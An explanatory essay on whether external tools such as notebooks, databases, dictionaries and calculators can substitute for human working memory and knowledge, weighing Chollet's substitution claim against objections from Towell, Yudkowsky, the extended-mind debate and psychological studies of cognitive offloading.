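# Can notebooks, databases and calculators substitute for internal cognitive capacity?

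## Chollet's argument and the main objection

Cognitive offloading means using a physical action or a tool to reduce the mental work a task requires. People do it when they write a shopping list, count on their fingers or work out a tip on a phone. Notebooks and databases are external stores, which only keep information until someone reads it back, while calculators and computer programs are processing tools, which also transform it.

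François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, thinks that a person with these tools already has, for practical purposes, largely the same speed and memory as a machine. The main objection is that a notebook stores items without increasing the number its owner can think about at once. If Chollet is right, a machine that matches people in intelligence will have a fairly small lead over people with good tools, but the lead could be very large on some problems if the objection holds, however good the notebook is.

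### The 2026 post

Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for machine learning, and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well people and programs cope with problems they have not seen before. He made his argument about tools in a short social media post in 2026. Its wording comes by way of Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, an essay in which he quotes the post and disputes most of it. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

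1. Intelligence is a conversion ratio. It measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations.
2. The ratio has an upper limit, an "optimality bound".
3. People are already close to the limit, so any further gain is marginal. Chollet compares the process to making a ball rounder when it is already almost a sphere.
4. Machines will have other advantages, namely processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but these are separate from intelligence.
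5. These other advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools." This is the substitution claim.

The familiar examples of calculators, databases and notebooks are Towell's words, added to explain what Chollet means by tools.

A machine could be no better than a person at turning experience into knowledge, yet think a thousand times faster and hold a whole library in active memory. Chollet's argument therefore depends on external tools closing that gap. His "mostly" allows for exceptions, and the dispute is largely about how big they are.

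Chollet's critics agree with him that intelligence is not a simple quantity like height. Towell says so, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of advanced AI, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's companion site. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and expect AI systems to be far above people at some things and below them at others.

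The idea of a conversion ratio goes back to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the test, summarizes the idea as how quickly you can learn new skills. In outline, the 2019 formula takes what a system has learned to do, gives more weight to tasks that differ a lot from what it had met before, and divides by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two students get the same mark, one after ten practice problems and the other after a thousand, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this measure.

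Chollet wrote the definition in the notation of algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics in which the complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) finds the formalisation unconvincing and points out that Chollet proves no theorems with this notation. The upper limit in the 2026 post therefore rests on argument rather than proof. Towell suggests Solomonoff induction as a candidate for that limit. It is an idealised method of prediction that considers every pattern a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can carry it out in full, and no one knows how close people come to it.

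Towell cites ARC as evidence that people come near, saying that humans score about 85% on it and AI systems significantly lower. The claim about AI was already out of date when he wrote it. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects Chollet's remarks on his weblog, records that OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on the original test in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model on the original test. The foundation's newest test consists of game-like puzzles, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it under the same conditions as other models. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported scores below 1% on that test.

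However, a score records how many puzzles a system solved, not how much practice it had beforehand, so it does not measure how efficiently the system learns. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even the low end is about 50,000 times as much. The true gap may be smaller, because the comparison leaves out everything a child learns by sight and touch. But the comparison still shows how a machine could beat people on ARC and lag behind them on Chollet's ratio, so high scores alone do not refute his third premise.

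### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet had given tools a central place nine years earlier, in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay against the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would soon far surpass humans. In Chollet's own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture as a whole, and the environment, not the brain, currently limits intelligence. Chollet wrote "We are our tools" and described human intelligence as "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization."

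Chollet gives tools different roles in the 2017 essay and the 2026 post. In 2017 he treated books, computers and mathematics as the larger part of human intelligence. In 2026 he treats intelligence as the conversion ratio alone, and tools make up for the speed and memory that people lack. The later version is easier to test, because one can give a person a notebook and see which tasks they do better. It also fits his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which describes a trained deep learning model as a kind of database, fixed after training and useful only for retrieval. Someone who thinks of machine memory this way will naturally conclude that a person with a database has much the same kind of memory.

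Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. On tools, he did not dispute Chollet's description of human intelligence as largely external, but asked why this should slow down a machine with a continuous, high-bandwidth connection to its own tools.

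Bandwidth here means the amount of information that passes between the user and the tool each second. A person reads a few words a second and writes more slowly, whereas a program can fetch a stored number and use it in far less time than a blink. So a machine can use the same tools much faster than a person can. This doesn't contradict the substitution claim, since people may still get most of what they need from tools. But it weakens the reassurance Chollet draws from that claim, because a person with tools will be competing against a machine with tools.

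If a person is assessed with a laptop, the machine they are compared with should have one too. Oberbrunner (2026) makes a related point in *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* He accepts "We are our tools" as more or less correct and links it to the philosopher David Chalmers's idea that a person's mind can extend to things outside the body. But he takes the claim as advice for building better machines, suggesting that many copies of one model, working together, could form a society with its own culture and tools.

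Chollet also claimed in 2017 that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers run a thousand times faster inside a simulated world, where they have computers but can't do new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, since the computers would not speed up with the researchers, but he found it hard to believe that it would not speed up at all. His argument depends only on the factor being well above one, not on its exact value.

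Yudkowsky's evidence on how well people combine their thinking is weaker. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the result to the low bandwidth of human speech. One game is weak support for such a general conclusion, and an online forum is only one way for people to think together.

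Part of Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also bears on Towell's essay. Both Chollet in 2017 and Towell in 2026 appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Chollet used it to deny that general intelligence exists, while Towell uses it to argue that people can be near the optimum only for the sorts of problem their ancestors faced. Yudkowsky answered that the average covers mostly patternless worlds, and the actual world is full of patterns.

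He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next toss of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. On a fair coin, the rule has no advantage over guessing but does little worse. On a biased coin, it soon does almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. The rule cannot detect that heads and tails alternate, which a person sees at once, so the person is the more general predictor. One method can thus be broader than another in the actual world, whatever the average over all possible worlds. This greatly weakens the argument from the theorem, though Towell may still be right that human thinking suits some kinds of pattern better than others.

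### Working memory and chunks

Towell's more specific complaint concerns working memory, the small set of items a person can keep active and relate to one another at once. People run into its limits when they multiply two three-digit numbers in their head, because they tend to forget the first partial product by the time they have worked out the last.

The psychologist George Miller gave the best-known estimate of short-term memory capacity in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People who heard a list of digits, letters or words could usually repeat back about seven. Miller counted in chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned through long practice to treat as one. The digits 1 7 8 9 1 9 1 4 1 9 4 5 are twelve chunks to a young child but three to anyone who knows the dates of the French Revolution and the two world wars. Miller also described a colleague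 who taught himself to rename groups of binary digits as ordinary numbers and could then repeat much longer binary strings.

Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001). He looked at tasks in which people had little chance to silently rehearse or group the items, and argued that rehearsal and grouping had inflated Miller's figure of seven. Towell uses the older figure, but the newer one, if anything, strengthens his argument, since people would then also be unable to take in relations among five, six or seven separate things at once.

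Chunks support the other side, because the limit applies to the number of chunks and the contents of each chunk are less tightly limited. A doctor who recognises a familiar illness can treat a dozen symptoms and test results as one item and still have room to think about the patient's other problems. But a person has to learn a chunk before using it, so chunks help less with patterns that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones Towell has in mind.

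### Five hundred variables in a notebook

Towell makes the simultaneity objection. He says you can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but you still have to reason about how they are related seven at a time. A pattern in all 500 that does not show up in any group of seven stays "invisible to you, even with perfect external storage." He calls the missing ability simultaneous composition and holds that working memory, rather than storage, limits it. A joint pattern is a regularity among many variables that cannot be seen in any smaller group of them.

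Earlier writers made versions of this objection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 of machines that would consider thousands of variables simultaneously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that digital minds could have larger working memories than people, which might let them intuitively grasp some subtle relationships that people can handle only through slow calculation. In Bostrom's version, people can still reach the answer through slow work, but in Towell's they cannot, at least for joint patterns.

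This route could be very laborious. 500 variables can form about 2.6 billion groups of four and about 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven. Someone who spent one second on each group of four, without sleeping, would need just over 80 years and would still miss every pattern that involves five or more variables.

Towell's argument has a gap, because nobody has to search in that way. Suppose that every page of the notebook lists 500 variables, each of them 0 or 1, and that the entries are random except that the number of 1s on each page is even. Any seven entries, or even any 499, look like coin tosses, so the rule is a joint pattern in the strictest sense. Yet anyone who knows the rule can check a page with almost no working memory, by going down the list and tracking only whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even.

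Checking the page is a decomposable problem, meaning that a person can solve it in small steps, each involving few items, without losing the answer. So a series of small steps can deal with a pattern even when no small group of variables shows it. Finding the rule without a hint is much harder than checking it, and a person who leafed through the notebook looking for small coincidences would never find it. Towell's objection is strongest when someone tries to discover a rule by inspection, and weaker when they have a method to follow.

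Towell thinks that important scientific problems are of the difficult kind. His main example is protein structure prediction by the AI system AlphaFold, and he adds climate modelling, materials design and drug discovery. He says that working through such problems in small steps loses the information that matters. He mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it, and it could be true of some of these problems and false of others.

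A passage in his essay also counts against him. He describes an older, mostly unconscious system beneath the narrow channel of conscious thought. This older system works in parallel and has no sharp limit on the complexity of the patterns it can learn. People use it to recognise a face or catch a ball. They may therefore be able to perceive a joint pattern if their tools present it in a form that perception can handle. Towell answers that they would get only a feeling, as when a mechanic correctly senses that an engine is about to fail but cannot say why. Whether such a feeling counts as having the pattern depends on what the person wanted from the tool.

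### Three senses of "substitute"

Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "substitute", or of Chollet's "access". A tool can substitute for a mental capacity by letting a person reach the same answer eventually, reach it in comparable time, or understand it equally well. A patient amateur with paper and pencil might eventually decipher a message that a code-breaking program can read at once. But if the message concerns an attack planned for tomorrow, an answer next year is useless. Someone who uses the program gets the answer in time but may have no idea how the cipher works, which matters if the enemy changes it next week.

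Chollet's argument is strongest as a claim that external tools let people reach the same answer eventually. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argues from the universality of computation that people with enough time and storage can work through whatever a machine can. Towell has to deny this for joint patterns, but the even-page example shows that it holds for at least some of them.

Reaching an answer in comparable time is a harder test than reaching it at all. Yudkowsky's point about bandwidth and Bostrom's contrast between intuition and slow calculation both concern time, and neither requires any answer to be out of human reach. A calculator or program may pass this test where a notebook fails, because it does the intermediate steps itself and the user reads only the result.

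That is also why understanding is the most demanding of the three. Towell points out that scientists can check AlphaFold's predictions by experiment, but he believes no human can follow the reasoning behind them. In October 2025, in a remark Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that to really understand a concept you have to invent it yourself in some capacity, and that understanding is "always self-built." By that standard, people can't get understanding from a database or a calculator just by reading off the answer, because they have to build it themselves with the working memory they already have.

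## A notebook in place of memory

### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

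Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory, ready for use. The address in Otto's notebook was also ready for use and guided him in the same way. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief all along, that part of it was on paper, and that his mind includes the notebook.

One might object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could be described the same way, as believing that the address was in her memory and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way because the extra step explains nothing, and Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks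 to 51st Street instead of 53rd, and only the words on the page account for the difference.

The example rests on a general rule, which Clark later called the Parity Principle. If something outside the head does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. The rule covers tools that process information as well as tools that store it. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements that David Kirsh and Paul Maglio made of people playing Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit.

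Rotating a Tetris piece on the screen is about three times as fast as rotating it mentally, but Otto's notebook is slower than Inga's memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that speed does not decide whether someone has a belief. They imagine Lucy, whose brain has a poor connection to its own memory. She takes longer than Inga to recall the address, but she still knows where the museum is. That seems right about belief, but slow recall is still a disadvantage when Lucy needs the address quickly, and Yudkowsky's complaint about bandwidth was about speed.

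Not every notebook would qualify as part of its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make it a good candidate:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it could be relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

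They call the first three conditions crucial and the fourth arguable, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing, for example through subliminal perception. A guidebook that a tourist opens once would fail the first condition. Clark defends the argument again in *Memento's Revenge*, named after a film whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. He keeps only the first three conditions in that paper, and says that Google on a phone would fail the one about automatic acceptance.

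Dependable access is enough, even if it is imperfect. Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark or in the shower, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep either, and it may be unreliable when she is drunk.

### Memory effects that a notebook lacks

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) defend the ordinary view that Otto's notebook is not part of his mind. They agree that the skull is not a special boundary in principle, but argue that, as things stand, all the processes that deserve to be called cognition take place inside it.

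They give two requirements for a cognitive process. First, it must involve "non-derived content", so something in it must have a meaning that does not depend on convention. The marks in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, whereas nobody had to agree on what Inga's thought would be about. Second, the process must work in the right way, and Otto's differs from Inga's because he has to turn pages and read.

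In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a close connection to a thinker is not enough to make a notebook part of that person's thinking. The heart pumps blood through the kidneys, which filter it, but the heart does not filter blood. They make the same point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

Clark has a good answer to the first requirement. Someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is using a conventional symbol, since people have agreed on what the overlap means, but picturing the circles is surely part of thinking. Adams and Aizawa admit that it is unclear how far every part of a cognitive process must have non-derived content. So Clark can say that a notebook can be one of the parts that don't need such content.

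The second requirement is more interesting here, because psychologists know a lot about how human memory works. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle (the primacy and recency effects), and they group items into chunks. Adams and Aizawa point out that photo albums, address books and strings tied around fingers have no such patterns in common, and they doubt that any science of memory could cover both the brain and such varied aids.

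One example in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) is negative transfer, in which earlier learning interferes with later learning. Suppose people memorise a list of married couples, including John and Sally. The experimenter then announces that everyone has divorced and remarried, and that John is now with Mary. People learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones, and more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names. But someone with a notepad can write down both lists and read from the second without interference from the first.

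His other main example is the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produce part of it themselves. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked one group to read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and another group to make up their own. When they later gave people the first word of each pair and asked for the second, the group that had made up its own sentences did better. People who could look up the pairs in a notebook would do equally well whoever had written the sentences. Rupert does not test this prediction, but it is hard to imagine a different result.

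In *Memento's Revenge* Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa, but his reply also applies to Rupert's objection. He claims that an entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role in guiding Otto's actions as a memory plays in guiding Inga's, and that this role makes it a belief. He never claimed that the notebook works like a brain. Memories in the head also differ from one another. A person who has learned a Latin text by heart may have to run through the first five lines to reach the sixth, and may not understand a word of it, but the text is still in their memory. Clark grants that human memories shift and merge while their owner is busy with other things and that written entries don't, but he says this makes no difference once the owner reads the entry.

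This reply does not answer another of Rupert's arguments, which concerns the telephone directory. Anyone with a phone could call directory enquiries and would accept whatever number the operator gave them. If the first three conditions are enough, that person already has a belief about the phone number of every stranger in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition rules this out, because nobody has consciously accepted all those numbers. But then a conscious act inside the head decides what counts as a belief, and the notebook looks like something a mind uses rather than a part of it. Rupert prefers this view, in which thinking depends heavily on tools but happens inside the thinker. Clark's later version drops the fourth condition, so it needs another way to exclude the directory.

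In a further reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark describes much of his argument with Adams and Aizawa as a failure of communication that hides a few real disagreements. Even these matter less to Chollet's claim about tools than they seem to.

### Doing the work of memory

The claim that a notebook can substitute for memory depends on whether it does the same work, not on whether it is part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa compare tools for thinking with long-handled shears, which let people cut thick branches even though the processes in the gardener's muscles do not extend into the shears. They accept that address books reduce the demands on long-term memory. One can therefore deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still agree with Chollet that it gives him most of what a better memory would.

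Seen this way, several of the differences that weaken Clark's argument are advantages of the notebook. An old list does not interfere with a new one, and Otto can look up an address without having made any effort to learn it. Adams and Aizawa reproduce a table by the psychologist Merlin Donald that compares records inside and outside the head. Records in the head are impermanent, hard to refine and limited in size. Records outside it have practically no limit on their size or number, and people can revise them as often as they like. Paper is therefore better than a brain for keeping a large amount of information unchanged for a long time.

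Rupert also describes how badly a notebook would serve someone in a long conversation. Both people have to keep track of what the other has said, what they have agreed on and which objections are still open. Someone who wrote everything down and leafed back to find the relevant remark would bring the conversation to a halt.

People manage it in their heads despite the narrow limits on working memory. Rupert explains how with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory. According to the theory, a person keeps a few cues active, and each cue gives quick access to a large, connected structure in long-term memory. If two friends have been arguing about whether to move to another city, one of them can bring back ten minutes of discussion just by saying "the rent". The same words in a notebook don't bring back the discussion for someone who has forgotten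 it. That person has to find the page and read it all again.

This matters for the simultaneity objection because it suggests that good cues, like chunks, let people reason about more at once, but only with material they have already learned. If someone has written an entry down without learning it, reading it back takes up one of the few places in working memory without bringing anything else to mind.

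Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, the notebook replaces only one kind of memory. Their argument is about standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking of them, and they allow that conscious experience may depend only on what happens inside the head. To plan a walk past five museums, Otto would have to read all five addresses and then hold them in mind together, as Inga would after remembering them. Clark and Chalmers mention extra short-term memory, but as a module that people might plug into their brains in the distant future.

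The philosopher Mark Rowlands went further than they did and called external records the true location of working memory. Rupert replied to him with the example of the conversation, which seems to me to refute the general claim.

### Experiments with written lists

Otto is imaginary, but psychologists have studied what happens when people with ordinary memories are allowed to write things down. Risko and Dunn (2015), in *Storing Information In-the-World*, gave people strings of letters to remember. They had to rely on memory alone in one condition and could write the letters down in the other. People wrote more often when the strings were longer, and those who had a smaller short-term memory, or believed they did, relied more on writing.

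Most people can't hold a long string of letters in mind, and a written copy gets around that limit completely. People often wrote down short strings too, even though it brought no measurable benefit. They may have wanted to save the effort of remembering, or they may not have trusted their memory.

This is good evidence for the simplest form of the substitution claim, in which a person stores items and later reads them back. But participants only had to reproduce the letters, not compare them or find a rule connecting them, so the experiment doesn't address the simultaneity objection.

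Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, studied what people remember after offloading. In three experiments with 172 participants each, people copied patterns on a screen and could look at the original again whenever they needed to. Each further look was a form of offloading, and the researchers made looking again harder for some participants.

In the first experiment, when looking at the original was made harder, participants checked it less often and memorized more of it. They did worse at copying but better on a surprise memory test afterward. Relying on the external store thus improved copying but reduced how much people learned. In the second experiment, people knew that the test was coming, and those who offloaded more still remembered less.

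In the third experiment, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss. So having the original in view does not by itself prevent learning. People seem to learn less mainly because they have no reason to try, and someone who decides to learn the material can use the store and still remember nearly as much as they would without it.

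That decision is easy to neglect outside a laboratory, where there is usually no test. A medical student who looks up the same drug doses in a notebook every day will get the right dose each time but may never learn them. The problem would appear only when the student had to consider several drugs together, as with a patient taking six, and had no chunks to think with.

External storage can also help people learn. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. People remembered the second list better if they had saved the first one before moving on. The benefit disappeared if they had reason to think saving was unreliable, or if the first file contained too few words to interfere with remembering the second.

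People probably stopped trying to hold on to the first list once they knew it was safe, so it interfered less with the second. In Rupert's example of the remarried couples, the notepad avoided interference because its owner did not have to learn anything, whereas the store in Storm and Stone's experiments reduced interference in the person's own memory. Of these results, this one supports Chollet best, because it shows that an external store can free internal capacity for something else. But it does not show that a store raises the limit on that capacity, since a person who stops thinking about the first list has only as much room for the second as they would have had without the first.

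### Upkeep and trust

Otto's notebook works well partly because Clark and Chalmers stipulate that he uses it well. He writes everything down when he learns it, finds the right page easily and always remembers to look. A real notebook owner has to do all of this, and each step takes time and some memory. An entry about a friend's allergy is useless to a host who forgets to check it before dinner. The problem would be worse for a real person with Alzheimer's disease, since the illness may take away the habit of opening the notebook as well as the memory of the facts in it.

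Someone else may also change what the notebook contains. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose objection Clark discusses, points out that external records are in a shared space where others can sabotage them. People therefore have good reason to be wary of what they read there, whereas they rarely have to ask whether somebody has tampered with their memory.

Clark replies that people often rely on the outside world without checking it. He mentions film clips in which large parts of the scene change while viewers are attending to something else, and many don't notice the changes. He thinks the brain treats the scene as a dependable store because such tricks are rare. If Otto discovered that someone was altering his notebook and began to check every entry, the notebook would, on Clark's account, stop being part of his mind.

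In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, Risko and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice changes to a list they have stored. Participants stored lists of words and could consult them during recall. On one occasion, the experimenters secretly added a word to the stored list. Most participants did not notice, and they reported the new word as one of the originals.

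Much like Otto, these people automatically accepted what they read. That supports Clark's view that a person can treat an external record like a memory, but it also shows how a dishonest person could deceive them by altering the record. Clark points out that human memory can be manipulated too, since an experimenter can lead a witness to misremember the colour of a car in an accident. But the experimenter has to influence the witness, while someone with access to a file can alter a thousand entries overnight without meeting its owner.

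A notebook's owner could keep a second copy in a safe place, which means more upkeep, or check each entry against memory. Checking against memory works only for entries the owner still remembers, which are the ones for which the notebook was least necessary.

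## Dictionaries and search engines in place of knowledge

Otto had once known everything in his notebook, because he wrote each entry down when he learned it. Dictionaries and search engines also give people facts they have never learned. If those facts can serve the same function as facts they already know, Chollet's claim covers almost everything ever published. Otherwise, these tools are much less useful to people who know little.

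### Children who look up words

Schoolteachers often ask children to look up a new word and write a sentence with it. For *How Children Learn Words* (1987), Miller and Gildea read several thousand of these sentences by American fifth and sixth graders, aged about ten to twelve. One child had written "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." Miller and Gildea concluded that the exercise was a waste of time.

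One child looked up "stimulate", found "stir up" among the definitions, thought of a sentence about stirring soup, and replaced "stir" with "stimulate". Another child found "eat out" under "erode", thought of a family that often goes to restaurants, and wrote "Our family erodes a lot." This kind of substitution was the most common error. When the children already knew the word, their sentences were usually all right.

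The definition of "stimulate" was correct, and the child used it sensibly. But "stir up" has more than one meaning, and the right one here is the sense in which a speech stirs up a crowd. Adults choose this sense without noticing because they already know roughly what people stimulate, such as an appetite, a nerve or an economy. The child needed some of this knowledge to learn the rest from the definition.

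Example sentences did not solve the problem. Children who read "The king's brother tried to usurp the throne" wrote sentences such as "The blue chair was usurped from the room." They had correctly worked out that usurping is a kind of taking, but not what kind. Three example sentences were no better than one. Miller and Gildea thought the children found it hard to combine three unrelated sentences and so used one and ignored the others. The children had all three in front of them, so the problem was not a lack of storage. This resembles the simultaneity objection on a very small scale, although some children may just have stopped reading once they had something to write.

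Children learn words much better from conversation and reading than from dictionaries. Miller and Gildea estimate that an average high school graduate knows about 80,000 words, including names and idioms, or about 13 new ones a day from the age of one. Teachers have time to teach only 100 or 200 words a year.

They describe an experiment in which Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett asked three-year-olds to hand over "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The other tray was olive, which the children called green or brown. A week later the children had forgotten the word "chromium", but they knew that olive was neither green nor brown. They had begun to fit a new colour among those they already knew, whereas the child with the soup could not do the same for a new word from a definition.

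### Pupils who read about baseball

A reader may know every word in a passage and still not follow it. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, compared the effects of reading skill and knowledge of the subject. They gave 624 pupils at an American middle school a test on baseball, which teachers read aloud so that poor readers would not be at a disadvantage. They then chose 64 pupils, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading skill and high or low knowledge of baseball.

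Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, which is one team's turn to bat. The account came in five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, and then retold it in words. At the end, the pupil summarised the whole passage. The average scores were:

| Group | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) | Ideas in summary (out of 197) |
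|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who didn't. Knowledge of the game made a difference of about 64 ideas in the retelling, compared with about 19 for reading skill. Recht and Leslie found no statistically significant effect of reading skill, and concluded that good readers who knew little about baseball did no better than poor readers who knew little. This conclusion is too strong, because good readers scored higher in every column of the table, and with groups of only 16, a real difference can fail to reach significance.

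The study also doesn't show that knowledge can replace the ability to read. *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on reading research, points out that the usual interpretation of the study reinforces the idea that readers needn't pay close attention to the text. But Recht and Leslie left out pupils with very weak vocabularies, so even their poor readers could probably recognise most of the words.

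The examiner encouraged the pupils to ask for help with any unfamiliar word, which gave them the equivalent of a dictionary, yet those who knew little about baseball still did badly. Recht and Leslie do not report how often anyone asked, but the answers might not have helped much. A pupil who asks what a double play is might learn that the fielders get two players out in one go. To move the right figures, the pupil also has to remember who was on which base and how many players were already out. A fan can treat all of this as one familiar situation, or chunk.

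The study has two limits as evidence about looking things up. The pupils had to work from memory, so the study does not show how they would have done with the passage and a rule book open. With enough time, a patient pupil might have moved every figure correctly. Recht and Leslie also could not assign knowledge of baseball at random, and pupils who knew the game probably liked it more and may have read the passage with more interest.

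### Why looking things up takes knowledge

Drawing on findings like these, the American educator E. D. Hirsch argued in *‘You Can Always Look It Up’ ... or Can You?* (2000) that people can look something up successfully only if they already know quite a lot about it. He was answering educators who said that schools no longer needed to teach detailed information because pupils could get it from a computer.

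His main reason is the limit on working memory. He says people can take in only three or four new items before they start to lose some. An expert who looks something up already knows most of the entry and has to attend to only one or two new points. A beginner finds new points throughout and loses some of them, so the expert learns more from the same entry.

Hirsch gives the example of an encyclopedia entry for "planet". It defines planets as non-luminous bodies that revolve around the sun, sometimes including asteroids but not comets or meteoroids, and extends the term to similar bodies that revolve around another star. This would help a reader who only wanted to know whether asteroids count. But someone who didn't know what a planet was probably wouldn't know what asteroids, comets and meteoroids were either, and might be puzzled by "another star" because they didn't know that the sun is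 a star.

He also cites an estimate by vocabulary researchers that readers need to know about 95% of the words in a text to understand it. The entry has 47 words, so no more than about two could be unfamiliar. The beginner could look up "asteroid", "comet" and "meteoroid" as well, but those entries would contain more unfamiliar words, and each search would make it harder to remember the original question. Miller and Gildea likewise point out that a reader using a dictionary has to stop reading, find the word, keep the original sentence in mind and compare it with each sense listed. Fourth-graders did little better than chance at choosing the right sense, even when they had only two to choose from.

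A person also has to know enough to realize that there is something to look up. Grapefruit juice can interfere with some medicines, but a patient who has never heard of this will not think to check whether it affects theirs. The child who wrote about the soup had no reason to consult the dictionary again, because "stir up" seemed to fit. In the ASCD interview *Core Knowledge and Standards*, Hirsch mentions a letter from a reference librarian whose student visitors did not know where to start looking.

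Some of Hirsch's evidence is weaker than his argument. In the studies of experts he cites, people solved physics problems and remembered chess positions, but they did not look anything up. He says that the children in Miller and Gildea's research usually forgot what they had been reading by the time they found the word, but their odd sentences cannot show this, because the exercise began with a single word and not a passage. He also reports that general knowledge correlates with academic achievement at 0.81, and social background at only 0.42. Achievement tests partly measure knowledge, so one would expect the first figure to be high whatever the cause. Hirsch also founded an organisation that promotes the kind of fact-filled curriculum he recommends.

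Technology has also made looking up words somewhat easier. Miller and Gildea suggested a computer program that would explain a word when a child pointed to it, and many phones and e-readers can now do this. The reader no longer has to search an alphabetical list and is less likely to lose track of the passage. But faster lookup does not reduce the number of unfamiliar words and ideas in the answer.

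A determined beginner could still read the encyclopedia's entries on the solar system one at a time, perhaps taking notes, and understand the definition of a planet by the end of the afternoon. This supports Chollet's claim if it means only that the beginner would eventually reach the same answer. But by then the beginner would have learned what stars, comets and asteroids are, so the encyclopedia would have been a way of acquiring knowledge rather than a replacement for it.

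### Search engines and recall

A different worry is that people learn less when they expect to be able to look things up. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) examined this in four experiments. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) describes two of them. In one, people read memorable statements and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. In the other, people remembered where to find a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

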